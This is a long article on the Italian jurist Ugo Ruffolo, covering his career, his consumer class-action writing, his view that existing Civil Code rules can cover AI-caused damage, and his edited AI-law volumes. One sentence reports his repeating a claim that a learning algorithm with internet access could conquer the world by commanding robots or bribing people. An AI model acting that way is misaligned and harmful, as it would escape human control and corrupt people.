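# Ugo Ruffolo, civil-law professor and scholar of AI law

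## Academic posts, legal practice and writing before 2017

Ugo Ruffolo (born 2 April 1942 in Soverato, Calabria) is an Italian jurist and practising lawyer. He held chairs in civil law and communication law at the University of Bologna, and for most of his career he wrote about consumers, advertising, the media and business. In 2017 he turned to artificial intelligence, arguing that existing law can cover the damage that AI systems cause.

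Civil law gave Ruffolo a basis for studying AI. In Italy, the Civil Code and the rules on defective products determine who pays when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a diagnostic program misses a tumour. Both are far older than the technology, so a lawyer who knew them could work on AI liability before there was any legislation on AI. Bologna Business School, in its profile *Ugo Ruffolo*, places him among the first in Italy to study how AI and law interact, especially in regulation and liability. However, schools write such profiles to recommend their teachers, and "among the first" is imprecise.

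### Fault, risk and defective products

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. The basic rule, in article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code of 1942, is that anyone who intentionally or carelessly causes another person unjust damage must compensate them. The victim has to identify the person responsible and prove fault. Guardigli (2022), in *La responsabilità vicaria*, an article on employers' liability in the digital economy, describes how industrialisation made it harder for victims to obtain compensation under this rule. Machines created more sources of danger. In large organisations, it was hard to identify the individual whose mistake had led to the accident, and sometimes nobody could establish the cause at all. A defendant who could show ordinary diligence owed nothing, so the victim received no compensation. Jurists therefore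 began to think of liability less as a sanction for the wrongdoer and more as a response to the loss.

The Code already contained exceptions to the fault rule, which differ in the defences they allow. Russo (2006) reviews them in *La responsabilità dei padroni e dei committenti nel contratto di somministrazione*. People who have charge of someone else, such as parents and teachers, avoid liability if they prove that they could not have prevented the act (articles 2047 and 2048). Anyone who carries on a dangerous activity must prove that they took every suitable measure to avoid the harm (article 2050). The keeper of a thing or an animal must prove a fortuitous event (articles 2051 and 2052). Russo points out that this proof concerns causation, not care, so even a perfectly careful keeper is liable unless an outside event broke the causal link. The strictest rule is article 2049, which makes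 employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their tasks, however well they chose and supervised them. This is strict liability, which requires no proof that the person liable was at fault.

Lawyers still disagree about how far article 2049 reaches and why. One school derived from it a general principle that a business must bear the risks it creates. Guardigli finds this theory incomplete because the article also covers families that employ domestic workers, which are not businesses. Since the second half of the twentieth century, courts have accepted a looser link between the job and the wrong, holding employers liable even where the job merely gave the employee the opportunity to do harm. Guffanti Pesenti (2023) criticises this reading as too wide and too uncertain in *La responsabilità dei padroni e dei committenti e l'invenzione dell'occasionalità necessaria*.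 The rules written for animals, workshops and employees had thus long been debated when lawyers began trying to apply them to machines that learn.

Product liability is a separate strict regime, which a European Community directive established in 1985 and Italy adopted into national law in 1988. The producer must compensate the harm that a defective product causes, without proof of fault, but the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and when it went on the market. The producer has several defences, of which the most important for new technology is the development-risk defence. It excludes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of release. The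 victim needs no contract with the producer, a point that mattered to Ruffolo in 2010. A new directive, adopted in 2024, replaces the old one for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### University posts

The highest permanent teaching rank at Italian universities is full professor, or *professore ordinario*. Under the rules in force when Ruffolo was building his career, a scholar who won the national competition for a chair first served as *professore straordinario*, in effect a full professor on probation. After a period of normally three years, a commission judged his work and confirmed him as *ordinario*. English readers tend to mistake the literal translation, "extraordinary professor", for a distinction. An adjunct professor has no permanent post and teaches a course under contract.

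The chronology comes from the CV on the University of Bologna's *Ugo Ruffolo* page. He was an assistant at La Sapienza in Rome in 1970 and a professor at the University of Calabria in 1973. From 1976 to 1979 he taught "Private Law Institutions", the introductory course in private law, at Perugia. He was *professore straordinario* from 1980 to 1984, and from 1986 to 1991 he taught at Luiss, a private university in Rome. The CV gives no starting date for the two Bologna chairs. A *professore straordinario* was usually then confirmed as full professor, which would put his confirmation at about 1984 and make Luiss a second teaching post.

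The heading of the same page lists Ruffolo as an adjunct professor in Bologna's Department of Legal Studies, but the CV beneath it says he is full professor of both civil law and communication law. Bologna Business School writes that he "has been" full professor, and Italian programmes and title pages call him *già ordinario*, "formerly full professor". He must be a former full professor, since he turned 84 in 2026 and Italian full professors retire at 70. The Bologna CV seems not to have been updated.

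Neither institution gives a date for his retirement. The letterhead of Ruffolo's *Class action* (2010), a set of notes from March of that year, still gives his title as "Ordinario di Diritto Civile". He continued teaching after he gave up the chair. The University of Bologna's *Ugo Ruffolo* page includes an April 2012 notice about private law for social-work students and an October 2024 notice about a seminar on AI and law.

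### Legal practice

Italian law allows professors to practise if they accept part-time status, and many professors of private law do so. Ruffolo heads a firm with offices in Bologna, Rome and Milan, and his letterhead already listed all three addresses in 2010. According to the University of Bologna, he has chaired or sat on the boards of "top-level companies" and works as a freelance journalist. Bologna Business School says he has served as a legal adviser and as a member of ministerial commissions. These profiles, from institutions where he teaches, show that he had a sizeable practice but name no company, ministry, client or case.

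Ruffolo recalls in the 2010 notes that a committee of the Chamber of Deputies, which he does not name, heard him in 2007 on the proposed class action. According to the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto della II Commissione permanente (Giustizia)* (2007), the Justice Committee was considering eight bills on a collective action for damages that November, including one from the government. By then Ruffolo had been writing about the issue for more than twenty years.

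### Consumers as a group

If a telephone company overcharges a million customers by ten euros each, the total is large, but no single customer will go to court over ten euros. Classical civil procedure provides only for a single claimant with a single right, and Italian jurists began to debate this problem intensively in the 1970s. Mariani's *La legittimazione ad agire negli interessi collettivi*, a doctoral thesis of 2009/2010, traces the roots of the debate to the labour movement of the late nineteenth century and describes two ways to understand an interest shared by many people. It can be a bundle of individual interests that coincide, in which case any one of those people might sue, or a single indivisible interest, such as clean air, which it seems more natural to entrust to a body that represents the group. It is also far from obvious that, if an association loses, the judgment should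 bind a consumer who never heard of the case.

Ruffolo entered this debate with a book, *Interessi collettivi o diffusi e tutela del consumatore* ("Collective or diffuse interests and consumer protection"), published in Milan in 1985. It covered the consumer side of the question, at a time when Italy had no consumer code and no general action for consumers as a group. Later writing on Italian collective actions cites the book's opening pages for an overview of how the discussion began.

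His own answers are easiest to follow in the notes he prepared for the Chamber of Commerce of Ravenna in 2010, just after the class action had become law. By then the 2005 Consumer Code offered three collective remedies. Under article 37, associations and chambers of commerce can ask a court to forbid unfair standard terms. Under article 140, consumer associations can ask a court to stop any conduct that harms consumers' collective interests, and a company that disobeys pays the state between 516 and 1,032 euros for each breach or day of delay. Only the third remedy, the class action of article 140-bis, provides compensation to consumers themselves.

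Parliament passed a first version of that article in December 2007, but the government repeatedly postponed it, and in July 2009 a new law replaced it before it had taken effect. Ruffolo considered the delay fortunate because he found the new text clearly better than the old, though technically uninspiring. Any member of the class could now bring the action, which the first version had reserved to associations and committees. The court could also order the company to pay, whereas under the first version it would have established liability and sent the parties to a conciliation chamber. Ruffolo thought the conciliation step served the self-importance of certain consumer associations more than it served consumers.

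He attached particular weight to defective products. The 2007 text had used the phrase "non-contractual unlawful acts", which some interpreters took to cover only wrongs committed within an existing consumer contract. On that reading, a person injured by a faulty appliance could not join a class action against the manufacturer if they had bought it from a shop, and neighbours of a polluting factory were also excluded. Ruffolo considered this reading mistaken. He welcomed the new text because it ended the doubt for products by allowing final consumers to bring a class action against the producer even without a direct contract, which he observed they usually lack in a modern economy. The new text still excluded the factory's neighbours, which he attributed to an ill-concealed distrust of a remedy from another legal culture.

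This is also the clearest evidence that he dealt with product liability before he dealt with AI. But the notes concern procedure, specifically how people harmed by a defective product can sue together. They don't cover what counts as a defect or how to prove one, which is where self-learning systems cause problems.

Ruffolo sought to reassure companies that feared the new class action. He wrote that it is "a megaphone that amplifies the voice of the individual", and that it creates no new rights but makes existing ones more effective. He argued that serious firms had little to fear and might even gain, since an economy in which consumers can enforce the rules regulates itself and is more competitive. At the 2007 hearing he had proposed that a judge should first check whether the claimant, and above all the claimant's lawyers, were equal to the task, much as American courts certify a class.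 Under the 2009 law, the judge assesses whether the claimant can adequately look after the interests of the class. Ruffolo took this to include the lawyers' preparation, experience and money.

His criticisms were mostly practical. The law applied only to wrongs committed after mid-August 2009, which he called incongruous because the rights themselves were older and only the procedure was new. It required "identical" rights, and since no two consumers suffer exactly the same loss, he argued that courts should read the word as "similar in kind". The first action filed blocked all later ones once the period for joining had closed, and he expected a race in which the quickest lawyers would beat the most reliable. He also worried that few people would join under Italy's opt-in system, in which a judgment covers only those who sign up. He regarded the American alternative, which covers everyone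 who does not opt out, as close to the limits of what the Italian constitution permits, because the constitution guarantees each person's right to go to court. He suggested letting people join within a reasonable time after a judgment against the company. Parliament adopted that solution in 2019, when it rewrote the class action and moved it to the Code of Civil Procedure, though nothing indicates that it drew on Ruffolo's notes.

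The most original part of the notes concerns the binding effect of judgments. A judgment normally binds only the parties, so a consumer cannot rely on a case that an association has won. Ruffolo based his solution on contract law, which lets two people make a contract for the benefit of a third. If a policyholder and an insurer agree that the insurer will pay the policyholder's daughter, for example, she can claim the money even though she signed nothing. Ruffolo proposed to treat collective actions in the same way, as claims that an association brings for the benefit of the consumers concerned. The judgment would give each consumer a right to accept or refuse, without binding them. He found a precedent in article 2932 of the Civil Code. If someone promises to conclude a contract and then refuses, a court can issue a judgment that takes the contract's place, and if the promise was for a third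 person's benefit, the judgment is too.

The idea was attractive because it needed no new statute, at least for the injunctions of articles 37 and 140. A more obvious solution is to extend judgments to outsiders only when they are favourable to them, but this is hard on the defendant, who can lose against everybody but win only against the one opponent in court. Ruffolo believed that his idea avoided this objection, which is doubtful. It gives the consumer an option instead of an extended judgment, but the company faces the same lopsided stakes. Ruffolo also complained that the 2009 law gave businesses no way to close a dispute for good, since everyone who had stayed out could still sue alone. Where a class action had been truly representative and well publicised, he would have given outsiders less time to bring their own claims.

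Ruffolo supervised *L'azione di classe*, Gueli's doctoral thesis at Bologna on the legal nature of the class action and the economic reasons for introducing it (Gueli, 2014).

### The journal and his reputation

From 1996 Ruffolo directed *Responsabilità, Comunicazione, Impresa* ("Liability, Communication, Business"), a journal from the law publisher Giuffrè. The title also fairly describes his own range. The University of Bologna credits him with essays, articles and monographs on consumer, competition, advertising, media, banking and health law, among other fields. Most of these fields concern how businesses deal with the public, through their products or through what they tell people. The journal also covered product liability, publishing an article in 2005 on the producer's liability and its possible reform from the standpoint of consumer protection.

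The highest praise for this work comes from Luca Mezzetti, professor of constitutional law at Bologna. His *Introduzione* to a 2021 volume on AI law calls Ruffolo a *conditor*, or founder, of advertising and communication law and of consumer law in the Italian legal system, and credits him with decisive contributions to the foundation of AI law. Mezzetti worked in the same department as Ruffolo, who edited the volume. Introductions of this kind tend to be complimentary, and Mezzetti opens his by saying he is honoured and embarrassed to write it.

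The chair and the journal give some support to calling Ruffolo a "founder" of communication law. The word is generous for consumer law if it means that he came first, because Pavia had hosted a conference on actions in defence of collective interests in June 1974, and a comparative volume on the protection of consumers and the environment followed in 1976, nine years before his book.

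## His argument that existing law can cover damage by AI

Ruffolo thinks that in countries with a civil code, judges can usually deal with injuries caused by self-learning AI by interpreting the rules they already have. Such systems form their behaviour from data and may go on changing it after sale. Lawyers often assume that these injuries reveal a gap in the law that parliament must fill, but Ruffolo considers most such gaps imaginary. He argued this in a 2017 essay on self-learning robotics and returned to it in 2019. His longest version is *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità*, a 2022 essay for the research foundation Astrid, in which he worked through the liability articles of the Civil Code. In a 2024 chapter he was still asking whether AI needs new rules.

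He prefers interpretation to new legislation for several reasons. A code is meant to be complete, so judges may use analogy and general principles in cases that its drafters never imagined. Some apparent gaps exist because the legislator chose not to regulate. Any unnecessary new rule can disturb the rest of the legal system in unforeseen ways. Driverless cars will also share the road with ordinary ones for a long time, so the old rules will still govern much of this mixed traffic. He would therefore keep new legislation mainly for technical rules in particular sectors. The one exception he allows is product liability, which may need some additions or clarifications.

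His main evidence is historical. The Code Napoléon, the model for many continental codes, had a full article on damage by animals but mentioned damage by things only in passing. French courts later based strict liability for machines and cars on that phrase. Ruffolo concludes that the law adapted to two centuries of industrial change almost entirely through interpretation, with product liability the only significant new legislation. His own account of Italy fits this conclusion less well, because Italian jurists insisted on fault for longer and the legislature wrote new articles in 1942 for dangerous activities (2050) and motor vehicles (2054). Article 2050 is now one of the two articles he relies on most.

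### Dangerous activities and things in custody

Ruffolo treats Article 2043, the general rule on fault, as a fallback. It covers a programmer or trainer if the victim can prove they were careless, which is difficult when the harmful behaviour emerged from data. Under Articles 2050 and 2051, the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

Article 2050 applies only to dangerous activities, and Italian courts have traditionally not treated carmaking or medicine as dangerous. Ruffolo argues that AI can make them dangerous, even where it improves safety overall. A driverless car may have far fewer accidents than a human driver and still be worse at noticing pedestrians away from a crossing. He cites a precedent in medicine, where courts began applying article 2050 to blood transfusions and blood products during the HIV epidemic.

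An expert group at Italy's Ministry of Economic Development took a similar view in July 2019. Ruffolo reports that the group thought new laws unnecessary because article 2050 could apply, and saw no reason to exclude robots that deal with people. He notes that he wrote much the same in 2017. Other scholars are less keen on article 2050. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro, who also favours using the existing code, called it "a rather disappointing text" in 2020.

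Ruffolo found further support in the draft AI Act of April 2021, which classed certain uses of AI as "high-risk" and required safety measures for them in advance. He inferred that the Act would in effect legally recognize these activities as dangerous, so that article 2050 would apply. This is plausible for a surgical robot, but much less so for software that screens job applicants, which the final Act of 2024 also classes as high-risk. The concern with such software is that it may violate applicants' fundamental rights, above all by discriminating against them, not that it may physically harm them.

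Article 2050 can still cover harm of that kind. Italy's 2003 data protection code applied it to damage caused by processing personal data, and such damage is often not physical either. But that code expressly referred to the article, which the AI Act does not do. The Act also leaves most safety requirements for cars, his favourite example, to the rules on vehicle approval. A court could treat the high-risk label as evidence of danger, but it would still have to consider what harm the system can do and how likely that harm is.

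Article 2051 leaves the keeper of a thing only the defence of a fortuitous event. Ruffolo thinks this article suits AI particularly well. The drafters of 1942 took a formula designed for animals and extended it to things without intelligence, so he sees no difficulty in applying it to things that now have some intelligence. He leaves open whether harmful learning can itself be the fortuitous event. If a keeper could plead that nobody could have predicted what the machine would learn, the article would be useless for the systems he has in mind. On the usual reading, the event must come from outside the thing, which counts against that plea.

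### Why he rejects the rules on children, employees and animals

Articles 2047 and 2048 concern people in someone else's charge. Ruffolo rejects applying them by analogy to a machine in training, as if it were a child. He argues that analogy requires the same rationale in both cases, and that the legislator designed these articles around human beings and their wrongs. Cerea, in *Responsabilità civile e sistemi "intelligenti"*, agrees, calling the analogy with articles 2047 to 2049 an avoidable distortion.

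Article 2049, which makes employers strictly liable for their employees' wrongful acts, matters more. If a bank replaces a clerk with software, its customers would be best off if the law treated the software as a clerk. Ruffolo objects that the article requires a wrongful act, and that the law judges wrongfulness by human consciousness and will. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, by contrast, regards autonomous software agents as "digital employees" and focuses on how they deal with people, regardless of what goes on inside them. Ruffolo replies that AI would remain non-human even if the law made it a person.

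That answer assumes the point in dispute. Ruffolo observes that courts have made fault steadily more objective, and that some now apply article 2049 when the "employee" is a company. He would reply that a company has human beings behind it. The question is still discussed in Italy. Crudeli's *Sistemi di intelligenza artificiale autonomi e responsabilità datoriale* has a section on the employer's strict liability for the wrongs of a "technological" subordinate.

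Ruffolo disagrees with the ministry's experts, who found the analogy between AI and animals, which article 2052 covers, "not without appeal". He argues that an animal has limited but general intelligence, learning that fire burns and that heavy objects fall, whereas AI in 2022 was still narrow. He adds that AI systems are manufactured things, for which the Code already has article 2051. General-purpose models have since weakened his point about narrowness, but not his point that AI systems are things. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because the keeper of an animal and the keeper of a thing have the same defence.

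### Algorithm liability

A driverless car may combine the work of a carmaker, a software company and the person who devised the learning algorithm. If that person only supplied an idea, they may be liable to their client under a contract, but an injured pedestrian has no product liability claim against them. Ruffolo considers this wrong for self-learning systems, because the algorithm determines what the product will become as well as what it is. He therefore treats the algorithm as a distinct component and its author as a component producer who is directly liable to anyone the product injures. He calls this *responsabilità da algoritmo*, or algorithm liability.

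Ruffolo argues that a learning algorithm is defective if it lacks built-in limits that stop the system from learning to break the law. He compares these limits with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, though he asks only for obedience to existing law, not for moral judgement. The standard is very demanding. Engineers can stop a car from exceeding a fixed speed, but nobody knows how to write "cause no unjust harm" as a limit that still holds after every later round of learning. Applied strictly, the test would treat almost any harmful learning as a defect.

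Ruffolo also wants the trainer to be liable, at least alongside the others. He defines a trainer as anyone who teaches the system or exposes it to experiences that shape its behaviour, which includes even an owner who only uses the machine somewhere unusual. He bases this liability mainly on article 2051, on article 2050 where the activity is dangerous, and at a minimum on article 2043.

EU legislation has since settled part of this. Directive 2024/2853 on product liability covers software, and the Italian government sent its draft implementing decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (Camera dei Deputati, 2026), to parliament on 7 August 2026. The draft treats software as a product unless it is free or open-source and comes from outside commercial activity. Components may be intangible, and judges must consider how a product's ability to keep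 learning after sale affects its safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. This would cover a company that retrains and resells a robot, but not an owner who only uses one.

It is less certain whether an algorithm's author counts as a manufacturer. Ruffolo accepts that an algorithm may be no more than a mathematical formula, and the directive's recitals exclude mere information, including bare source code, from the definition of a product. A researcher who publishes a formula that others build into a car probably isn't a manufacturer, though a company that sells learning software is.

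Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds that the directive largely follows the old regime, except for its updated provisions on digital products and its rules that make proof easier. This is close to the exception Ruffolo allowed. Italy has until 9 December 2026 to comply. On 16 September, the Justice Committee was still hearing consumer representatives, lawyers and professors on the draft, according to Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026). If Italy is late, its courts will have to interpret the old provisions in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

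### Article 2050 alongside product liability

The development-risk defence excuses producers from product liability for undiscoverable defects, which is a serious obstacle for victims of new technology. Ruffolo argues that if a technology changes so quickly that such defects are likely, making products with it is a dangerous activity under article 2050. That article would then apply even where the defence rules out product liability.

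This may help victims less than it seems, because Ruffolo accepts that judges must assess the producer's safety measures by the knowledge and technology of the time. A producer who did everything then possible would therefore escape liability under article 2050 as well. But the producer has to prove this and show that the measures addressed the general danger. A producer who fell short must pay even for harm that the missing measures would not have prevented.

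Italian courts have already applied article 2050 to producers of gas cylinders, fireworks, medicines and blood products, and in 2009 the Court of Cassation dealt with it in a tobacco case. Some jurists object that EU law has harmonised product liability, so member states may not offer victims more generous rules in the same field. Ruffolo replies that they misread the Court of Justice, which allows claims on other grounds "such as" fault or hidden defects. He reads these as examples and counts article 2050 among the other grounds, since it concerns dangerous activities whether or not the product is defective. He also argues that the opposite view leads to an odd result, because if the same accident destroyed a family's furniture and a company's equipment, only the company could rely on article 2050.

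The new legislation helps his argument but does not settle it. According to the directive's recitals, published by the Consiglio dell'Unione europea (the EU's Council of ministers), member states may not keep stricter or looser rules within the directive's scope, but claims on grounds other than the manufacturer's liability for a defect remain possible. An amendment text from the Parlamento europeo gives certain forms of strict liability for operators as an example, so those grounds need not involve fault. The draft before the Camera dei Deputati also preserves claims under other liability regimes. None of these passages mentions article 2050. Where the only danger is the defect itself, a court could still decide that the claim is really one for product liability.

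### An illustration: a van that learns to brake late

In this invented case, a courier firm buys a driverless van in January 2027. The van keeps learning from its trips and receives software updates from the manufacturer. For months the firm uses it in a logistics park where people on foot always wait for vehicles, and the van learns to brake late. It then hits a pedestrian on a public road. The table applies Ruffolo's reading of the Code, together with the draft rules on products.

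| Defendant | Rule | What the defendant could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Courier firm, as owner | Article 2054 | Somebody used the van against its will. This does not help if a construction or maintenance defect caused the accident |
| Person in command, as driver | Article 2054 | They did everything possible to avoid the accident, with the same exception for defects |
| Courier firm, as keeper | Article 2051 | A fortuitous event, such as wholly unforeseeable conduct by the pedestrian, caused the accident |
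| Courier firm, as trainer | Article 2043 | Nothing, unless the pedestrian first proves that it was careless to let the van learn there |
| Manufacturer | Product liability | Nobody could have discovered the defect at sale or while the manufacturer controlled the van |
| Manufacturer | Article 2050, if the activity is dangerous | It took every suitable safety measure |
| Author of the algorithm | Product liability, if the algorithm is a component | The same development-risk defence, or that the van's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect |

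Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer's best defence was that the defect probably did not exist at sale, since the van learned to brake late only afterwards. On Ruffolo's theory, the van was already defective when sold because it lacked a limit that would have prevented this learning. The draft before the Camera dei Deputati would remove this defence for software defects for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. The pedestrian would then no longer need Ruffolo's theory to defeat the defence.

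The driver's position is the least certain. Ruffolo treats the person in command as a driver, even in a car without a steering wheel or pedals, because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver. But since July 2022, an amendment to the convention has allowed an automated driving system to satisfy that requirement under certain conditions.

Ruffolo also applies existing law to unavoidable collisions. Under the rules on necessity, drivers may save themselves or sacrifice themselves for others, so he concludes that nobody may impose the "heroic" choice on them through the car's software. A car programmed to sacrifice its occupants might even be defective. But his method leaves open whether necessity can justify a choice that someone programmed months earlier. He doubts it, and cites the German Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law that allowed the state to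 shoot down hijacked aircraft.

### Electronic personality

In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Ruffolo calls the idea naive. A robot can pay only from assets someone has given it. If its fund holds 50,000 euros and the injuries cost 400,000, a victim who can sue only the robot goes uncompensated for the other 350,000, while the producer, owner and trainer pay nothing. He compares the fund to the *peculium*, the separate property with which a Roman slave could run a business.

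Ruffolo concedes, however, that making the robot liable would not automatically release everyone else from liability. If they all remained liable, the fund would give the victim extra security. His objection therefore holds only if electronic personality replaces existing liability.

Article 2043 requires intent or negligence, and Ruffolo argues that it is unclear what either would mean for a machine. If judges ignored the requirement for robots, someone injured by a robot would be compensated, while someone injured in the same way by a blameless human would not. If they kept it, they would have to invent a robotic form of negligence. The European Parliament later changed course, declaring in October 2020 that legal personality for AI was unnecessary. Ruffolo welcomed the change, along with the Parliament's view that liability law needed specific adjustments rather than a complete overhaul.

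Ruffolo is much more open to protections for AI entities. He suspects that if society comes to see them as beings rather than things, the law will eventually give them some form of recognition. He notes that the law gradually gave some protection to slaves, and later to animals, while still treating them as property. He doubts that human-like self-awareness should be the only test, and takes seriously Teubner's alternative, the capacity to decide and communicate. But he doesn't say which entities would qualify or what rights they would have. He also thinks authorities should be able to restrain, correct or even delete a dangerous AI without proving its guilt, which would leave an AI "person" with far weaker protection than a human.

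### Proof and insurance

The AI Act imposes safety duties but gives injured people no right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have given claimants access to evidence and let courts presume a causal link in some fault cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault claims still depend on national law, as they did in Ruffolo's argument.

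Italy passed its own AI law, Law 132, in September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 24 empowers the government to make rules on compensation for damage by AI. The government's draft decree reached the Senate on 24 June 2026 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The explanatory report describes the draft's civil provisions as procedural tools for injured people, which fits Ruffolo's preference for leaving the general grounds of liability unchanged.

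Ruffolo's argument is weaker on how victims can prove their case. Articles 2050 and 2051 relieve them of proving fault, but they must still prove that the activity or the thing caused their injury. Ruffolo notes that diagnostic systems can give reliable answers without explaining them, yet he offers little help to a patient who has to show that such a system went wrong. The product liability draft before the Camera dei Deputati would let a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The court would also have to presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant showed that it was likely. Italian judges could already draw inferences from known facts, but they could hardly have derived rules this specific from the 1942 Code.

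Ruffolo did call for legislation on insurance. When discussing driverless cars, he proposed either compulsory insurance that would pay limited compensation even when nobody is liable, or a fund financed by certain producers. The June draft lets victims sue the insurer directly but does not make insurance compulsory, according to *Danni da intelligenza artificiale*, a July 2026 article in NT+ Diritto. The right to sue the insurer does not help victims if the defendant is uninsured.

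## Edited volumes, courses and seminars on AI law since 2017

Ruffolo set out much of his argument on liability in books he edited, which also included chapters by other lawyers, scientists and company executives. The first, published in 2017, covered only liability. By 2024 his books and his seminar course at Bologna also covered contracts, health care, copyright, online platforms and the courts.

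### From liability to a general treatise

*Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* ("AI and liability") appeared in 2017 with Giuffrè, the publisher of Ruffolo's journal. It contains the essay on self-learning robotics in which he raised the idea of algorithm liability. Andrea Amidei, later his regular co-author, wrote about the European rules, and Maria Costanza wrote about businesses that use robots.

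Ruffolo's *Intelligenza artificiale. Il diritto, i diritti, l'etica* (2020) was much larger, with 31 chapters over some 650 pages. The section on liability has only three chapters, and the rest range from ethics, privacy and employment to criminal justice, tax and advertising. The contributors include fifteen full professors, the presidents of the Council of State (Italy's highest administrative court) and of the Milan court, and the head of IMA, a maker of packaging machines.

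The wider scope included contracts, which require two parties who agree. That requirement is hard to apply when a program negotiates and accepts the terms without anyone reading them. In the chapter on contracts, Francesco Di Giovanni considers whether the machine could itself be a party and how far the traditional idea of agreement can be extended, then turns to rules on how businesses may use such machines. On health care, a lawyer from the Gemelli hospital in Rome and a co-author discuss who is liable when doctors rely on AI.

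Marilù Capparelli, a legal director at Google, wrote the chapters on copyright in works made by AI and on AI inventions. She knows the subject from practice, but choosing her also had a drawback, because Google has a commercial interest in how the law treats these works and inventions.

Two senior jurists, Guido Alpa and Augusto Barbera, wrote prefaces. Alpa, a professor of civil law, called the book "a true treatise" and praised its completeness. He also noted that manuals on AI law already existed, so its breadth was what set it apart. The book is less unified than the word "treatise" suggests, since each author wrote on their own specialty and Ruffolo's theory of liability fills only a few chapters.

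### The Bari volume and the lectures

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI for consultation, before the AI Act. *Intelligenza Artificiale tra etica e diritti* (Uricchio, Riccio and Ruffolo, 2020) collects responses to it from lawyers, engineers, doctors and economists. Antonio Uricchio is a professor of tax law at Bari, and Giuseppe Riccio wrote the chapter on criminal procedure. The book grew out of conferences held by GP4AI, an association of professionals interested in AI, so it was less Ruffolo's own project than the others. His chapter, on algorithm liability and electronic personality, takes up 14 of the book's more than 700 pages.

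The Bari volume added practical cases. Some chapters describe AI systems for managing water, sorting court judgments, finding missing people and detecting insurance fraud. Others examine how tax authorities use AI and what it can do for deaf communities.

In his preface, Ruffolo argues that the real novelty is a machine's ability to learn, not faster computation. He repeats a claim that a self-learning algorithm on a computer with internet access could conquer the world by commanding robots or bribing people. He concludes only that a sufficiently advanced system may find data its creator never meant it to use, so controlling the training data may not be enough to control what it learns.

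The Turin publisher Giappichelli released a fourth collection, *XXVI lezioni di diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("26 lectures on AI law"), in 2021. Mezzetti's introduction warmly praises Ruffolo, the volume's editor. The book was closely tied to his teaching, and about two thirds of its authors spoke in his Bologna course between 2021 and 2024. Ruffolo wrote five chapters alone and a sixth with Amidei.

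The lectures covered in more depth subjects where AI is used to judge or sort people. Three chapters on credit scoring cover lenders' and insurers' use of algorithms to assess customers. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor discuss COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and compare several tests of fairness using a simplified example. One test requires the program to classify the same share of each group as high-risk, while another requires a given score to correspond to the same actual rate of reoffending in every group. When the groups' actual rates differ, an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both tests.

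Ruffolo also argues in the lectures that a machine can commit an offence. He compares it to a company, which the law can punish even though it has no body to imprison. The comparison is weaker for penalties than for guilt, because a fine hurts a company's owners, whereas a robot has only the money someone has given it.

### A role for AI in court

Outside liability, Ruffolo's most developed proposal concerns judges. In his preface to the Bari volume, he describes the problem as a conflict between certainty and justice in the individual case. Citizens and businesses need predictable judgments so that they can foresee the legal consequences of their actions, but they also need a judge who treats their case with empathy, can let the law evolve and gives explicit reasons. The possible uses of AI range from only classifying documents and making calculations to openly proposing a decision, which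 the judge would be free to reject but might have to address in the judgment.

In *Giustizia predittiva e machina sapiens quale “ausiliario” del giudice umano*, Ruffolo compares a judge's AI assistant to an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, who gives an independent opinion on how the judges should decide a case. The judges need not follow that opinion. Ruffolo suggests that human judges should have to consider the AI's conclusions but could depart from them if they gave reasons. This would give the AI more weight than an Advocate General has, since the Court's judges do not have to explain why they disagree with one.

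He is also concerned about judgments that change the law. A statute normally applies only to future conduct, but a new judicial interpretation applies to the past conduct in the case being decided. If a company follows an interpretation that courts have accepted for ten years, and the court abandons it in the company's own case, the company loses over conduct it had good reason to think lawful. Under Ruffolo's proposal, the machine would presumably predict the established result, and the judge would have to justify the change openly.

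Agreeing with the machine would take less work than disagreeing, so a judge with hundreds of pending cases would have a reason to accept its conclusion. Requiring judges to give independent reasons even when they agree would reduce this pressure. A system trained on old judgments would also repeat their mistakes. Roberto Bichi, then president of the Milan court, was more cautious in the 2020 treatise. He argued that deciding a case means giving reasons, and favoured a "weak" AI that assists the judge.

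Italy's 2025 AI law reserves for judges all decisions on the interpretation of the law, the facts and the evidence. Ruffolo's proposal fits this rule because the judge still decides. But a duty to respond to a machine's output would probably require new legislation, whereas he usually prefers to interpret existing rules.

He returned to the subject in April 2022 at a conference in Rome in memory of Beniamino Caravita, a constitutional lawyer who had written for the 2020 treatise. The title of Ruffolo's paper in *Social Network, formazione del consenso, intelligenza artificiale* places algorithmic decisions "alongside the primacy" of human ones.

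### The work with Andrea Amidei

Amidei contributed to all of these books. In most of them Ruffolo wrote about the Civil Code and Amidei about European law, especially product liability and safety rules. The division was useful because Ruffolo's argument depends on how the Code and European law fit together. Amidei taught computing and law at Bologna's Cesena campus and by 2024 was also a research fellow at Pavia.

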